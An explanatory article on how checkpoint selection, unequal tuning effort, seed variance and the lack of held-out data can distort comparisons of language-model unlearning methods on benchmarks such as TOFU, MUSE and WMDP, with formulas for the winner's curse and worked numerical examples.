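# Checkpoint selection and tuning effort in comparisons of language model unlearning methods

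## How unlearning methods are compared, and where choices enter

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge and keeps the rest. For a large language model, the knowledge to remove might be one person's private details, the text of a copyrighted book, or facts that would help someone build a weapon. The forget set is the data behind that knowledge, and the retain set is data whose knowledge the model should keep. The surest way to unlearn is to train a new model without the forget set, and this retrained model is the usual standard for judging other methods. Retraining a large model for every deletion request costs too much, so most methods are approximate. They train the existing model a little further to damage its knowledge of the forget set.

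Papers rank these methods in tables, where each row usually represents one model. But each method can produce many models, depending on the settings and when the experimenter stops the run. The choice of which model to report can determine which method ranks higher. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, note that comparisons typically use a single saved model per method, and they call the resulting rankings unreliable for this reason.

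### One comparison, from model to table

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) built *MUSE*, a benchmark for unlearning BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. For the news part, they took Llama-2 7B, which was released before the articles appeared, and trained it further in two ways. Training on both the forget set and the retain set produced the target model, to which unlearning is applied. Training on the retain set alone produced the retrained model. This retraining took little compute because only the last, small stage of training had to be repeated. Nobody has such a retrained model for a commercial model whose forget set lies somewhere in the original training data.

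The experimenter next runs unlearning with a chosen method and configuration, meaning a full set of values for the method's settings. For gradient ascent, NPO and their variants (all explained below), Lee and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.00001 and ran for at most ten epochs, or passes through the forget set. A checkpoint is the model as saved at one moment of a run. One configuration at one checkpoint is a candidate, a model that could be reported in the results table, and all the candidates tried for a method make up its sweep. Saving a checkpoint after each of ten epochs gives ten candidates with one learning rate and forty with four.

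Every candidate needs a forget score, which measures how much forget-set knowledge the model still shows, and a utility score, which measures its performance on what it should keep. In MUSE, both can be measured with questions about the articles, scored from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the right answers. On forget-set questions, the target model scored 63.9 and the retrained model 33.1. The retrained model scored above 0 because even a model that never saw the articles gets some of the words right. On retain-set questions, they scored 55.2 and 55.0. An ideal unlearned model would therefore score about 33 on the forget set and 55 on the retain set. A model that scores 0 on the forget set has lost more than intended, which is called over-unlearning.

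Researchers then choose which candidate to report. The selection score is the number used to pick the candidate, and the reported score is the number in the results table. Lee and colleagues took the first epoch at which utility fell below the retrained model's, or the tenth epoch if it never did. For gradient difference, their table lists 31.0 on forget-set questions and 27.3 for utility. Utility on the retain set was therefore both the selection score and a reported score.

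### The methods and the settings each exposes

Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct next words a low probability. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set and pushes the loss up. It has little to tune beyond the learning rate and the number of epochs, which matter for all the other methods too. Gradient difference adds a second term to protect the retain set:

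$$L(\theta) = -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the two losses on the right are average prediction losses on the forget set and the retain set, and training minimises the whole expression. The retain weight λ sets how heavily a rise in the retain loss counts against a rise in the forget loss. Suppose some change to the weights would raise the forget loss by 3 and the retain loss by 1. With λ = 1 the total moves by −3 + 1 = −2, so training favours the change. With λ = 5 it moves by −3 + 5 = +2, so training avoids it. Researchers have not agreed on a value for λ. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gave the two terms equal weight, *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) settled on 2 after a search, and *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues,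 2025) tried 1, 2, 5 and 10.

KL-regularised ascent keeps the first term and replaces the second with a penalty that grows as the model's predictions on the retain set move away from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. Its extra setting is the weight of the penalty.

NPO, short for negative preference optimisation, also lowers the probability of forget-set answers, but it weakens the push as an answer becomes less likely than it was under the original model. A setting called β controls how quickly the push weakens. Under the loss proposed in *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), an answer already a thousand times less likely than before still gets about two thirds of the full push at β = 0.1, but only about 6 per cent at β = 0.5. Lee and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 and Wang and colleagues chose 0.5, so two papers can both report results for NPO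 even though their procedures behave quite differently. Experimenters often add a retain term with its own weight. SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model, uses the average log-probability per token (a word or a piece of one), and has an offset, δ, to set as well as β.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the model's internal activations instead of its answers. At a chosen layer, it steers the activations for forget-set text towards a random vector and holds those for retain-set text near their original values. The experimenter must choose the layer and a steering coefficient, which sets the length of the target vector. "I don't know" training teaches the model to refuse forget-set questions while it continues to train on the retain set, with a retain weight to balance the two.

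### Benchmarks and forget metrics

Besides MUSE, two benchmarks appear often. TOFU, by Maini and colleagues, has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, and the task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. It uses ordinary released models, so it comes with no retrained model. The goal is to reduce accuracy to 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

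Word overlap is a crude forget metric because a model can match the wording of an answer and still get the fact wrong. Extraction strength is 1 minus the smallest fraction of a memorised answer that must be supplied before the model completes the rest exactly. Take the ten-word answer "Her father was a florist and her mother a judge", and count each word as one token. If the model completes it correctly from the first two words, extraction strength is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. If the model needs the first nine words after unlearning, the score is 0.1. Wang and colleagues attacked unlearned models in four ways, including jailbreak prompts and brief retraining, and found extraction strength the most reliable of the metrics they tried. Dorna and colleagues also ranked it first among twelve metrics.

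Forget quality, a metric from TOFU, compares the unlearned model with the retrained model. For each forget-set question, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio for both models, which is the probability the model assigns to some wrong answers relative to a paraphrase of the right one. They then compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. Forget quality is the p-value of that test. By convention, a value below 0.05 means the models are distinguishable. A model trained on the forget set that had unlearned nothing scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. A high value means only that the test found no difference. Still, forget quality has an advantage over extraction strength because it penalises a model for unlearning too much as well as too little.

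### Why stopping and settings matter so much

A model stores the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep in the same weights, so more forgetting tends to come with more damage. Maini and colleagues measured forget quality and utility after every epoch and found that most runs lost utility as they gained forget quality. Some models produced gibberish after only two epochs. One answer about an invented author's career ended by repeating the word "running".

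Utility and forgetting do not always change steadily in one direction during a run. With gradient difference and "I don't know" training, utility first dropped sharply while forgetting improved, then utility slowly recovered while forgetting weakened. An experimenter who stops such a run one epoch later may get a model that retains more of the forget set.

Zhang and colleagues call the worst case catastrophic collapse. Under gradient ascent, forget quality rises briefly and then falls, while utility drops to zero. This happens because the loss has no upper bound, so an example the model has already forgotten keeps changing the weights about as much as before. The model may therefore come close to the retrained model and then move past it. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly. Even so, on the MUSE news articles, both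 gradient ascent and plain NPO ended with 0.0 on the forget set and 0.0 for utility.

Those zeros mean that utility collapsed within a single epoch. Lee and colleagues' rule chose the first checkpoint with utility below 55.0, so the checkpoint before it, or the target model if there was none, must have scored 55.0 or higher. No model was saved between the two, so there was no intermediate checkpoint to choose.

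Some settings can also leave a run with too little effect. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, tested unlearning in models that take both images and text. In one example, they ran "I don't know" training at four learning rates, and only the highest worked. At the other three, accuracy on the forget set had barely changed after eight epochs. They also compared KL-regularised ascent with RMU at two shared learning rates, scoring each method by its retain-set performance minus its forget-set performance on held-out examples. At 0.00001, RMU scored clearly higher and KL-regularised ascent looked useless. At 0.00005, KL-regularised ascent scored far higher than RMU. Although both methods used the same learning rate in each comparison, the choice of that rate determined which one scored higher.

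### Three ways the choice of row can decide the result

The numbers below are invented. Methods A and B each ran once for five epochs, starting from a target model with 70 per cent accuracy on forget-set questions and a utility of 71. Lower forget accuracy and higher utility are better, and the difference is utility minus forget accuracy.

| Epoch | A: forget accuracy | A: utility | A: difference | B: forget accuracy | B: utility | B: difference |
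|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 70 | 8 | 50 | 66 | 16 |
| 2 | 45 | 68 | 23 | 38 | 62 | 24 |
| 3 | 27 | 61 | 34 | 33 | 60 | 27 |
| 4 | 12 | 35 | 23 | 28 | 58 | 30 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 25 | 56 | 31 |

A and B each win under two of four rules that a sensible person might choose. If we compare each method's largest difference, A wins, 34 to 31. If we compare the last epoch, B wins, 31 to 3. If we compare the lowest forget accuracy among checkpoints with a utility of at least 60, A wins with 27 against 33. Lowering the minimum utility to 55 makes B the winner, with 25 against 27.

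Selection leakage is choosing a candidate using the same test data or test metric used to report its result. Suppose the numbers above come from the test questions. A's 34 would then be reported because it was the highest of five, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck. On new questions of the same kind, A's third checkpoint might score 29 while B's fifth scores 31 again, which would reverse their order. Chew and colleagues avoided this leakage by choosing candidates on the training examples and reporting on held-out ones. They ran gradient ascent at four learning rates for eight epochs and scored every epoch, so they had 32 candidates on each of their four real-world subsets and reported one per subset.

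Tuning is unequal when the experimenter searches harder for a good score from one method than from another. If the experimenter scores B at all five epochs but A only at the second and fourth, A's best difference is 23 and B wins easily. The number of configurations tried can also differ. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), another benchmark for models that handle images and text, lists 3 configurations for gradient ascent, 9 for gradient difference and 27 for a method called MIP-Editor. MIP-Editor has more settings to vary, which explains some of the gap. But its search budget, meaning the number of configurations, candidates or computing hours spent on tuning, is nine times that of gradient ascent in the same table, and a larger search has more chances to find a good score.

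The remaining problem is reporting only the best point of a sweep, which can mislead even when the search was equal and the test data clean. For example, method A might score 34 at one of five epochs and 23 at the epochs on either side, while method B stays between 27 and 31 from the third epoch onwards. A table of best scores would make A look slightly better, but someone who has to unlearn new data without a benchmark to guide them might well prefer B. *MLUBench* (2026), which tests repeated unlearning requests, describes a grid search over learning rates, epochs and other settings for every baseline, then reports results for the best configuration of each. Readers cannot tell a method like A from a method like B when the results include only the best configuration.

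## Why the best of many scores overstates a method

Every test score depends partly on luck, including which questions are in the benchmark and the order of the data in the unlearning run. Picking the highest of many scores favors lucky ones, so that score tends to overstate how good its candidate is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse.

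### How the overstatement grows

Suppose, for simplicity, that all candidates have the same true score and that each measured score is independently either σ too high or σ too low, with equal chance. A single score is then right on average. With two candidates, the better score is too low only if both are, which happens a quarter of the time, so on average it is too high by ¾σ − ¼σ = 0.5σ. With four candidates, all the scores are too low only one time in sixteen, and the average excess of the best score rises to 0.875σ.

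Measured scores vary more smoothly than that, and the usual assumption is independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. Write Φ(x) for the chance that one score's error stays below x standard deviations. The chance that all n errors stay below x is then Φ(x)ⁿ, and averaging over the largest of them gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] = \mu + \kappa_n \sigma, \qquad \kappa_n = n \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \varphi(x) \, dx$$

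where μ is the true score they all share and φ is the normal density. The blog post *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) has the same integral in a form that also covers the second best, the third best and so on. A computer evaluates it at once:

| Equally good candidates | Average excess of the best score | Excess when σ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03σ | 0.031 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.046 |
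| 20 | 1.87σ | 0.056 |
| 60 | 2.32σ | 0.070 |

The excess grows fastest over the first few candidates. Going from 4 to 60 candidates multiplies the search by fifteen but only a little more than doubles the excess. κ is often approximated as √(2 ln n), but Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that this holds only for large n. For four candidates it gives 1.67, while the correct value is 1.03. When lower scores are better, as with most forget metrics, the lowest of n scores falls below the true value by the same amount.

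σ depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. For accuracy on N questions, this contributes a standard error of √(p(1−p)/N), where p is the true accuracy. At 50 per cent accuracy, that is 7.9, 3.5 and 2.5 percentage points for TOFU's forget sets of 40, 200 and 400 questions, so a σ of 0.03, or 3 percentage points, is ordinary for a test of a few hundred questions. Halving this error takes four times as many questions.

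### Sixty candidates against four

Suppose two methods, A and B, are equally good: every candidate of either has a true score of 0.60, and the noise in measured scores has a standard deviation σ of 0.03. The experimenter tries 60 candidates for A and 4 for B, and reports the best score of each. On average, A's best score will be 0.670 and B's 0.631. This lead of about 0.04 comes entirely from trying more candidates for A.

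A will also win about 94 per cent of the time, because all 64 candidates are equally likely to score highest and 60 of them belong to A. Someone who repeated the comparison five times with the same unequal searches would probably see A win all or nearly all of them, and might take that as strong confirmation that A is better.

If the two winners are scored again on fresh questions, each has an expected score of 0.60 and the expected lead is zero, because the new errors are independent of the ones that decided which candidates won. Both winners need to be rescored. If only A is, B keeps the 0.031 it gained by luck and appears to be ahead.

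The lead disappears only on average. In any single comparison the two fresh scores still carry noise of 0.03 each, so their difference has a standard deviation of 0.042, which is slightly more than the false lead was. What fresh data removes is the systematic advantage of the heavier tuner. What remains is a fair but noisy contest, and only a larger fresh test makes it less noisy. Hu and Tang met the same limit with language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. Hu and Tang found that rescoring on 64 unused questions removed the average bias of the reported gain, while single estimates were still off by about 6 points. (Where to get unused questions, when the forget set is all there is, is a matter for the section on held-out data.)

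### Why ten checkpoints are not ten candidates

The table assumes that each candidate has its own independent luck. Checkpoints from one run do not. They come from the same starting model and the same data order, they answer the same test questions, and two neighbouring ones will give the same answer to most of them. Suppose that any two candidates' errors have correlation ρ. Part of each error is then common to all the candidates, and it moves all of their scores up or down together without helping any one of them to win. Only the rest can mislead the choice, and the average excess falls to

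$$\kappa_n \, \sigma \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

At ρ = 0.8, sixty candidates give an excess of 1.04σ, about the same as four independent ones. Checkpoints can easily be this correlated. For example, two checkpoints with 50 per cent accuracy on 200 questions have ρ = 0.8 if they disagree on 20 of the questions, half in each direction. Anyone who has saved the answers to each question can calculate ρ for their own sweep. Hu and Tang did this for rewrites of a single instruction and found that candidates shared roughly half of the noise variance in their measured gains.

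The excess also shrinks when the candidates differ in true quality, because a candidate that is far behind is unlikely to win by luck. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, recomputed their simulations and confirmed that the expected disappointment falls as the true values move further apart. Unlearning sweeps often contain many poor candidates, such as every checkpoint after a collapse, and these add little to the excess.

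*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined the scores of 173 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks. If the systems had been equally good and the noise in their scores independent, the top score would have been almost 5 points too high. To estimate the actual excess, Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller random sets of tasks and measured how far the top scorer's result on each set exceeded its score on all 500. Rescaled to the full test, their estimate was 0.9 points, on a leading score of 79.2 per cent. This was still more than the margin in 7 of the 13 cases in 2025 when a new system raised the top score.

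A sweep contains at most as many independent tries as it has candidates. When most of the candidates are neighbouring checkpoints, the number of separate runs is probably a better estimate of the number of independent tries. The luck involved in picking the best score can still decide a close comparison.

### Real gains from a larger search

Candidates usually do differ in quality, so a larger search also finds models that really are better. For example, someone who tries twenty learning rates will probably get closer to the best one for a method than someone who tries two.

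Hu and Tang give a formula that separates the two effects. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores and e that of the noise they do not share. With both normally distributed, the winner's measured lead over the average of its sweep is

$$\kappa_n \sqrt{s^2 + e^2}$$

on average, and a share s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real. The rest is luck.

If A and B have the same spread of quality, s = 0.03, around the same average of 0.60, and the noise stays at 0.03, half of each winner's lead over that average is real. A's best of 60 will measure about 0.698 and B's best of 4 about 0.644, so A leads by just over 0.05. On fresh data the same two models will score about 0.649 and 0.622. Half of A's lead remains, and more fresh data won't remove it, because A's selected model is better than B's.

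It would still be a mistake to call A the better method, because B would have produced an equally good model with 60 candidates. Held-out data corrects inflated scores but doesn't remove this second advantage, which comes from searching more candidates. Only a matched search removes it (the section on equal search covers how to match one). A paper can therefore use properly held-out test data and still make an unfair comparison, and a reader who checks only for a validation split will miss it.

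### What tuning did to comparisons in other fields

Cawley and Talbot (2010) documented this problem earlier in machine learning, in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They compared three classifiers, programs that sort examples into two classes, on thirteen data sets, most of them split into training and test data in 100 different ways. When they tuned each classifier separately for every split, the average ranks were 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08, with no detectable difference. They then tuned one of the three with a popular shortcut, which finds good settings on each of the first five splits and uses the median for all the splits. Its average rank improved to 1.23, against 2.38 for both of the others, a statistically significant difference that Cawley and Talbot call entirely spurious.

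The shortcut biased the results partly by letting some test examples influence the tuning. It also produced a bias with no reuse of test data, because the median of five tunings is steadier than any one of them. In their other experiment, which is closer to an unlearning sweep, they chose settings once, using all the data, and only then split the data for testing. Although the method had only two settings to tune, its measured error rate was too low on all thirteen data sets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. In many cases the bias was about as large as the typical difference between competing algorithms.

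Cawley and Talbot also found that more tuning can give a worse model. They compared a classifier that had one scale setting for all input features with a version that had a separate scale for each. The second version includes the first as a special case, so with perfect tuning it would do at least as well. Instead, it had a significantly higher test error on most of the data sets. On the heart disease data, its error was 22.8 per cent, against 16.7 for the simpler version, even though it did better on the score used for tuning. When the selection score is noisy and there are enough settings, a search can fit the noise. A larger search therefore does not always improve a method with many settings, and the method's reported score is especially suspect if nobody has checked it on other data.

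Metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together, is the best-known case of a whole field overstating its progress. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that most papers had no validation set. They reported the highest of several test accuracies measured during training, which amounts to choosing the best checkpoint on test data. Many papers claimed relative improvements of more than 100 per cent over the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. Musgrave and colleagues put 14 methods on the same network, gave each 50 rounds of automatic search scored by cross-validation on the training classes, and then trained each method ten more times with the chosen settings. Published accuracy had risen steeply over the years, but in this comparison newer methods were barely more accurate than older ones. On one measure for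 a set of bird photographs, the contrastive loss had the highest accuracy, 68.1 per cent.

Test-set tuning was not the only cause of that. The papers had also used stronger networks for new methods than for old ones, and many had copied poor baseline numbers from an implementation with badly chosen settings (a margin of 1, where the best value was around 0.1). Musgrave and colleagues corrected all these faults at once, so their result does not show how much each one contributed.

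A more recent experiment isolates the effect of selecting on the test set, and its results are fairly reassuring. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and text classifiers. In each search they tried 30 random configurations, picked one winner by validation score and one by test score, and compared the two on the test set. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, picking by test score gained between 0.08 and 0.18 percentage points. On a much smaller set of sentence pairs, it gained 1.0 to 1.6 points. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 searches, both rules picked the same configuration. The gain was mostly smaller than the ordinary variation between repeats, and the ranking of the models changed on only two of the five benchmarks, where one pair of neighbours swapped places.

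Unlearning researchers still have reason to worry about selecting the best of many scores. Fregonara and colleagues gave every model the same 30 configurations, so every model's score rose by about the same amount and the models' ranking stayed the same. This supports equal searches, but it doesn't justify comparing a method given 60 candidates with one given 4, or, as in the *Open-MMUnlearning* table, one given 27 configurations with one given 3. The gains they found were also largest, relative to the noise, on the smallest data sets, and a forget set of 40 or 200 questions is smaller still.

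### Noise from training seeds and unlearning seeds

Scores vary with the choice of questions and also with randomness in the runs. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and it fixes things such as the order of the training data. An unlearning experiment uses a training seed for the run that produces the model with the knowledge, and an unlearning seed for the run that tries to remove it. Researchers commonly repeat the unlearning run several times, always starting from the same trained model.

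Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, show why that can fall short. Suppose an experimenter trains I models and unlearns each of them J times. The variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{unlearn}}^2}{J}\right)$$

where the first term comes from differences between trained models and the second from differences between unlearning runs on the same model. Raising J shrinks only the second term. With one trained model, a thousand unlearning runs leave the first term untouched.

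To separate the variance between trained models from the variance between unlearning runs, Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 image classifiers for each setting and unlearned each of them ten times. When the UNSIR method was used to remove a whole class of images, the variance of forget accuracy was 38.6 squared percentage points between trained models and 22.9 between unlearning runs. One deterministic method had a variance of 455 between trained models (a standard deviation of about 21 points) and zero between unlearning runs. Anyone who repeated that method on a single model would get the same score every time and might conclude that the method was stable. But when the task was to remove a subclass, training on random labels had a much higher variance between unlearning runs (43.4) than between trained models (7.2).

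Training usually costs more than unlearning, so a fixed budget calls for a compromise. Let c_train be the cost of training one model and c_unlearn the cost of one unlearning run with its evaluation. Minimising the variance for a given total cost gives

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{unlearn}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2} \cdot \frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{unlearn}}}}$$

rounded up, and the experimenter then trains as many models as the budget allows. Say that training takes 10 minutes, unlearning with evaluation takes 2.5, and the two variances are equal. The formula gives J = √4 = 2. Two hours then pay for eight trained models with two unlearning runs each. If the overall standard deviation of a score is 0.04, the average has a standard error of 0.012. Spending the same two hours on 44 unlearning runs from one model leaves it at 0.029.

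The number of seeds that Lanyon and colleagues recommend depends heavily on the method. They calculate that estimating forget accuracy to within about one point either way, with 95 per cent confidence, takes 12 trained models with 4 unlearning runs each for a method called Bad Teacher, 184 with 3 each for UNSIR, and 1,749 with one each for the deterministic method above. These numbers are averages over cases that vary widely, but training 1,749 models for one row of a table is clearly impractical. Some methods will therefore be compared without precise averages, and a small difference between two of them means little.

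There is less evidence for language models. Lanyon and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on TOFU with five training seeds and ran each unlearning method once per model, on the smallest forget set. With gradient ascent, results from individual seeds spanned nearly the whole possible range of both utility and forget quality. Five seeds are few, and one run per model cannot separate variation between trained models from variation between unlearning runs. But retraining took only about ten minutes per model, so time is a weak reason not to retrain small models. Most comparisons on TOFU and MUSE start from the target model that the benchmark supplies, so they don't measure variation between trained models.

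Scores have appeared to vary less when only the unlearning run is repeated. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests an extra loss term on top of SimNPO, on TOFU with a 3-billion-parameter model and three seeds. The term raised a combined unlearning score by 0.100, with a standard deviation of 0.003. It also reduced how quickly the model regained the forgotten answers under brief retraining by 0.101, but with a standard deviation of 0.032, about ten times as large. If single scores had a standard deviation of 0.003, the best of 60 equally good candidates would gain only 0.007 by luck, but at 0.032 it would gain 0.074. An experimenter therefore needs an estimate of σ for each metric, and metrics that involve an attack on the model may well need the most repeats.

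Such figures probably understate the total noise, because all the repeats use the same questions and so leave out variation from the choice of questions. A standard deviation estimated from three runs is also very rough. If the noise is normally distributed, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about half the estimate to six times it.

### Rerunning the chosen configuration

Testing a saved model on new questions does not remove the luck of the run that produced it. If a run happened to get a favorable data order, its model will score better on both old and new questions. That is fine for someone who only wants to deploy that model, but a comparison of methods is a claim about how each method will perform the next time someone runs it.

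The remedy is to fix everything the search decided, including the stopping epoch or the rule that picks it, then rerun the chosen configuration with several new unlearning seeds and report the average and spread of those runs. Because the new seeds played no part in the search, the average is unbiased for that configuration. This takes little extra compute, since only the winner of each sweep needs repeating. Scoring the new runs on questions the search did not use corrects for luck in both the seeds and the questions.

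The average should exclude the run that won the search. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), on language models that write by filling in masked words, describes rerunning its chosen TOFU configuration with two additional seeds and reports the mean of all three runs. Word overlap on retain-set questions varied little across runs, at 0.794 ± 0.008 for one model and 0.857 ± 0.018 for the other. But a mean of three runs that includes the selected one keeps a third of that run's chance error, so if the selected run scored 0.06 too high by chance, the mean would still be 0.02 too high.

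Using several seeds is becoming more common in language model unlearning. *UCD* (2025) averages its own method and all the baselines over three seeds, and *BLADE* (2026) gives means and standard deviations over five. Whether such averages are free of selection luck depends on which seeds the search used. If the experimenter chose the configuration with the best five-seed average and then reported that average, the result is still the best of many scores. Averaging over five seeds reduces the seed noise, and the overstatement it causes, by a factor of √5 (about 2.2), but removing that overstatement requires new runs.

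## Holding out data when the forget set is known in advance

Machine learning researchers usually keep test data out of tuning because the finished model will meet examples that nobody has seen yet. They choose between candidates on a validation split, which they never use for the reported score. Unlearning seems to be an exception because whoever requests a deletion specifies the data to delete. The experimenter therefore has the whole forget set before the run begins, and it is not obvious what is left to hold out.

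### The case for tuning on the forget set, and the replies

Dorna and colleagues argue that the usual rule about holding out data does not carry over to TOFU and MUSE. The task in these benchmarks is to erase one known set, so they consider it permissible to check the model against that set repeatedly and adjust the settings until the forgetting is thorough. But they rule out tuning on metrics that require a retrained model, such as TOFU's forget quality, or fresh data from the same source as the forget set. A developer with a real deletion request usually has neither, so tuning on these metrics would give settings that nobody could find in practice. They select models by the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a utility score, which is low if either score is low. They leave open whether the metrics used to choose a model must differ from those used to rank it.

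In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue that a benchmark without held-out questions encourages people to fit the questions, and they demonstrate this with a crude filter. TOFU's question-answer pairs nearly always contain the author's full name, so the filter searched each question and response for the name of a forgotten author and replaced the response with a refusal whenever it found one. It refused every forget-set question for the two smaller forget sets and 99.7 per cent for the largest, without harming retain-set answers, even though the model's weights were unchanged and it still contained every fact.

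The published method ECO failed in a similar way by accident. ECO uses a classifier to recognise forget-set questions, then corrupts their internal representation before the model answers. For WMDP, its developers trained the classifier on the test questions instead of the articles the benchmark supplies for unlearning. The evaluation software puts a line naming the topic before each question, and the topics of the harmless questions generally included the word "college". The classifier had picked up on that word, and when Thaker and colleagues removed the line, its accuracy fell to 37 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

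These two examples involve methods designed around a test, so they are weaker evidence about tuning. Someone who tries four learning rates for NPO has far fewer ways to exploit a prompt header. But tuning can still have a milder version of the problem. If the selection score uses only the usual wording of a question, it cannot distinguish a candidate in the sweep that has lost a fact from one that has only learned to avoid the answer under that wording.

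Chew and colleagues object more generally that earlier benchmarks for models with image input score forgetting and retention on the same examples that the unlearning run used. They concede that this may be good enough when the target is an exact string, such as a credit card number or a password.

### Strings, facts and concepts

That concession settles much of the dispute. The main question is whether the forget set contains everything the model must unlearn or only a sample of it.

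When the forget set is a list of leaked passwords, it contains everything the model is meant to forget. A score on the full list therefore has no sampling error from the choice of items, and picking the best candidate by that score does not favor one that was lucky in which items were tested. Dorna and colleagues are right about this case. The prompts are still a sample, however, because a model that no longer produces a password after one lead-in may still produce it after another.

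A fact can be phrased in countless ways, so a forget set of questions covers all the facts but very few of their phrasings. For a concept such as a landmark, the images vary too. WMDP is even less complete, because its questions are a proxy for a large body of hazardous knowledge. A model that had lost only those answers would be about as dangerous as before. Thaker and colleagues suggest reserving "unlearning" for removing the influence of specific training data, and calling the suppression of a topic "censorship" or "alignment". Of these two tasks, only removing the influence of specific data comes with a full list of what to forget that can be used for tuning.

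The argument for tuning on the forget set also does not apply to the retain set, because nobody can list everything a model should keep. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) used NPO to make Llama-3.2-3B forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster while training it on retain questions about related subjects. Accuracy rose from 27.7 to 76.5 per cent on those training questions but fell from 36.0 to 20.8 per cent on held-out questions at the same distance from the topic. An experimenter who measured utility only on the training questions would have reported a large improvement and missed the drop on the held-out ones.

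Dorna and colleagues also have deployment in mind, where one developer has one model to fix and can keep adjusting it. But a ranking of methods has to hold for future unlearning requests with other data, and even a complete forget set represents only one request.

It helps to check both whether the unlearning run trained on the held-out data and whether the experimenter looked at scores on that data while choosing a candidate. Papers often rule out training on the data but allow the experimenter to use its scores this way.

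### Other questions about the same facts

The simplest design keeps every fact in the unlearning data and holds out some ways of asking about each fact. Holding out the facts themselves would usually be a mistake. If the unlearning data omits the birthplace of an author the model is supposed to forget, a method may well leave that fact in the model, which would not satisfy the person who asked for the deletion.

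Peleg and colleagues built their benchmark, SUITE, in this way. For the Challenger disaster, they wrote questions about 25 facts in three forms: direct (how many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?), reverse (which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?), and indirect, which refers to the disaster of January 1986 without naming the shuttle. Each question has 15 further wordings. One language model wrote those used for training and another wrote those used for testing, so that a method could not succeed by fitting one model's style. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of the wordings elicits it.

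The table gives the percentage of the 25 facts that Llama-3.2-3B still revealed after unlearning on direct questions alone.

| Model | Direct questions | Direct or indirect questions | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 |

When tested with direct questions, the model still reveals one fact after RMU and four after NPO. When indirect questions are also counted, it reveals 20 facts after RMU and only 7 after NPO. Someone who tuned and compared the methods only on direct questions would have chosen the wrong one, and would not have seen that both fail on reverse questions.

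Peleg and colleagues then added reverse questions and a more varied retain set to the training data. NPO's leakage on reverse questions fell from 92 per cent to 0, while RMU still revealed 96 per cent of the facts on them. NPO's leakage on direct or indirect questions fell from 28 per cent to 12, although the training data contained no indirect questions. The indirect questions therefore tested generalisation, but their scores were probably not independent of tuning. The published sweeps score each setting on all three question forms, so the experimenters apparently saw the indirect scores while choosing settings.

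Held-out questions are a weak safeguard if they look just like the others. Thaker and colleagues trained a classifier on half of the WMDP questions and half of the harmless ones, and used it to block hazardous questions. With the classifier, biology accuracy was 31.7 per cent on the unseen half and 32.8 per cent on all the questions, compared with 63.7 per cent without it. By that comparison, the classifier had not overfitted. But it had removed nothing from the model, and when they trained it on WMDP's articles instead, it recognised the questions no better than chance.

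Unlearning methods have more trouble with questions in a new format. Thaker and colleagues joined two TOFU questions into one prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about an author to keep. In their example, ECO answered both correctly, and a model trained to refuse forget-set questions refused both. They also changed harmless multiple-choice questions by replacing one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is common in WMDP's unlearning data. The original model generally did slightly better on the changed questions, but the accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU dropped by 28 per cent. They recommend that benchmarks include held-out questions in formats absent from the public test set.

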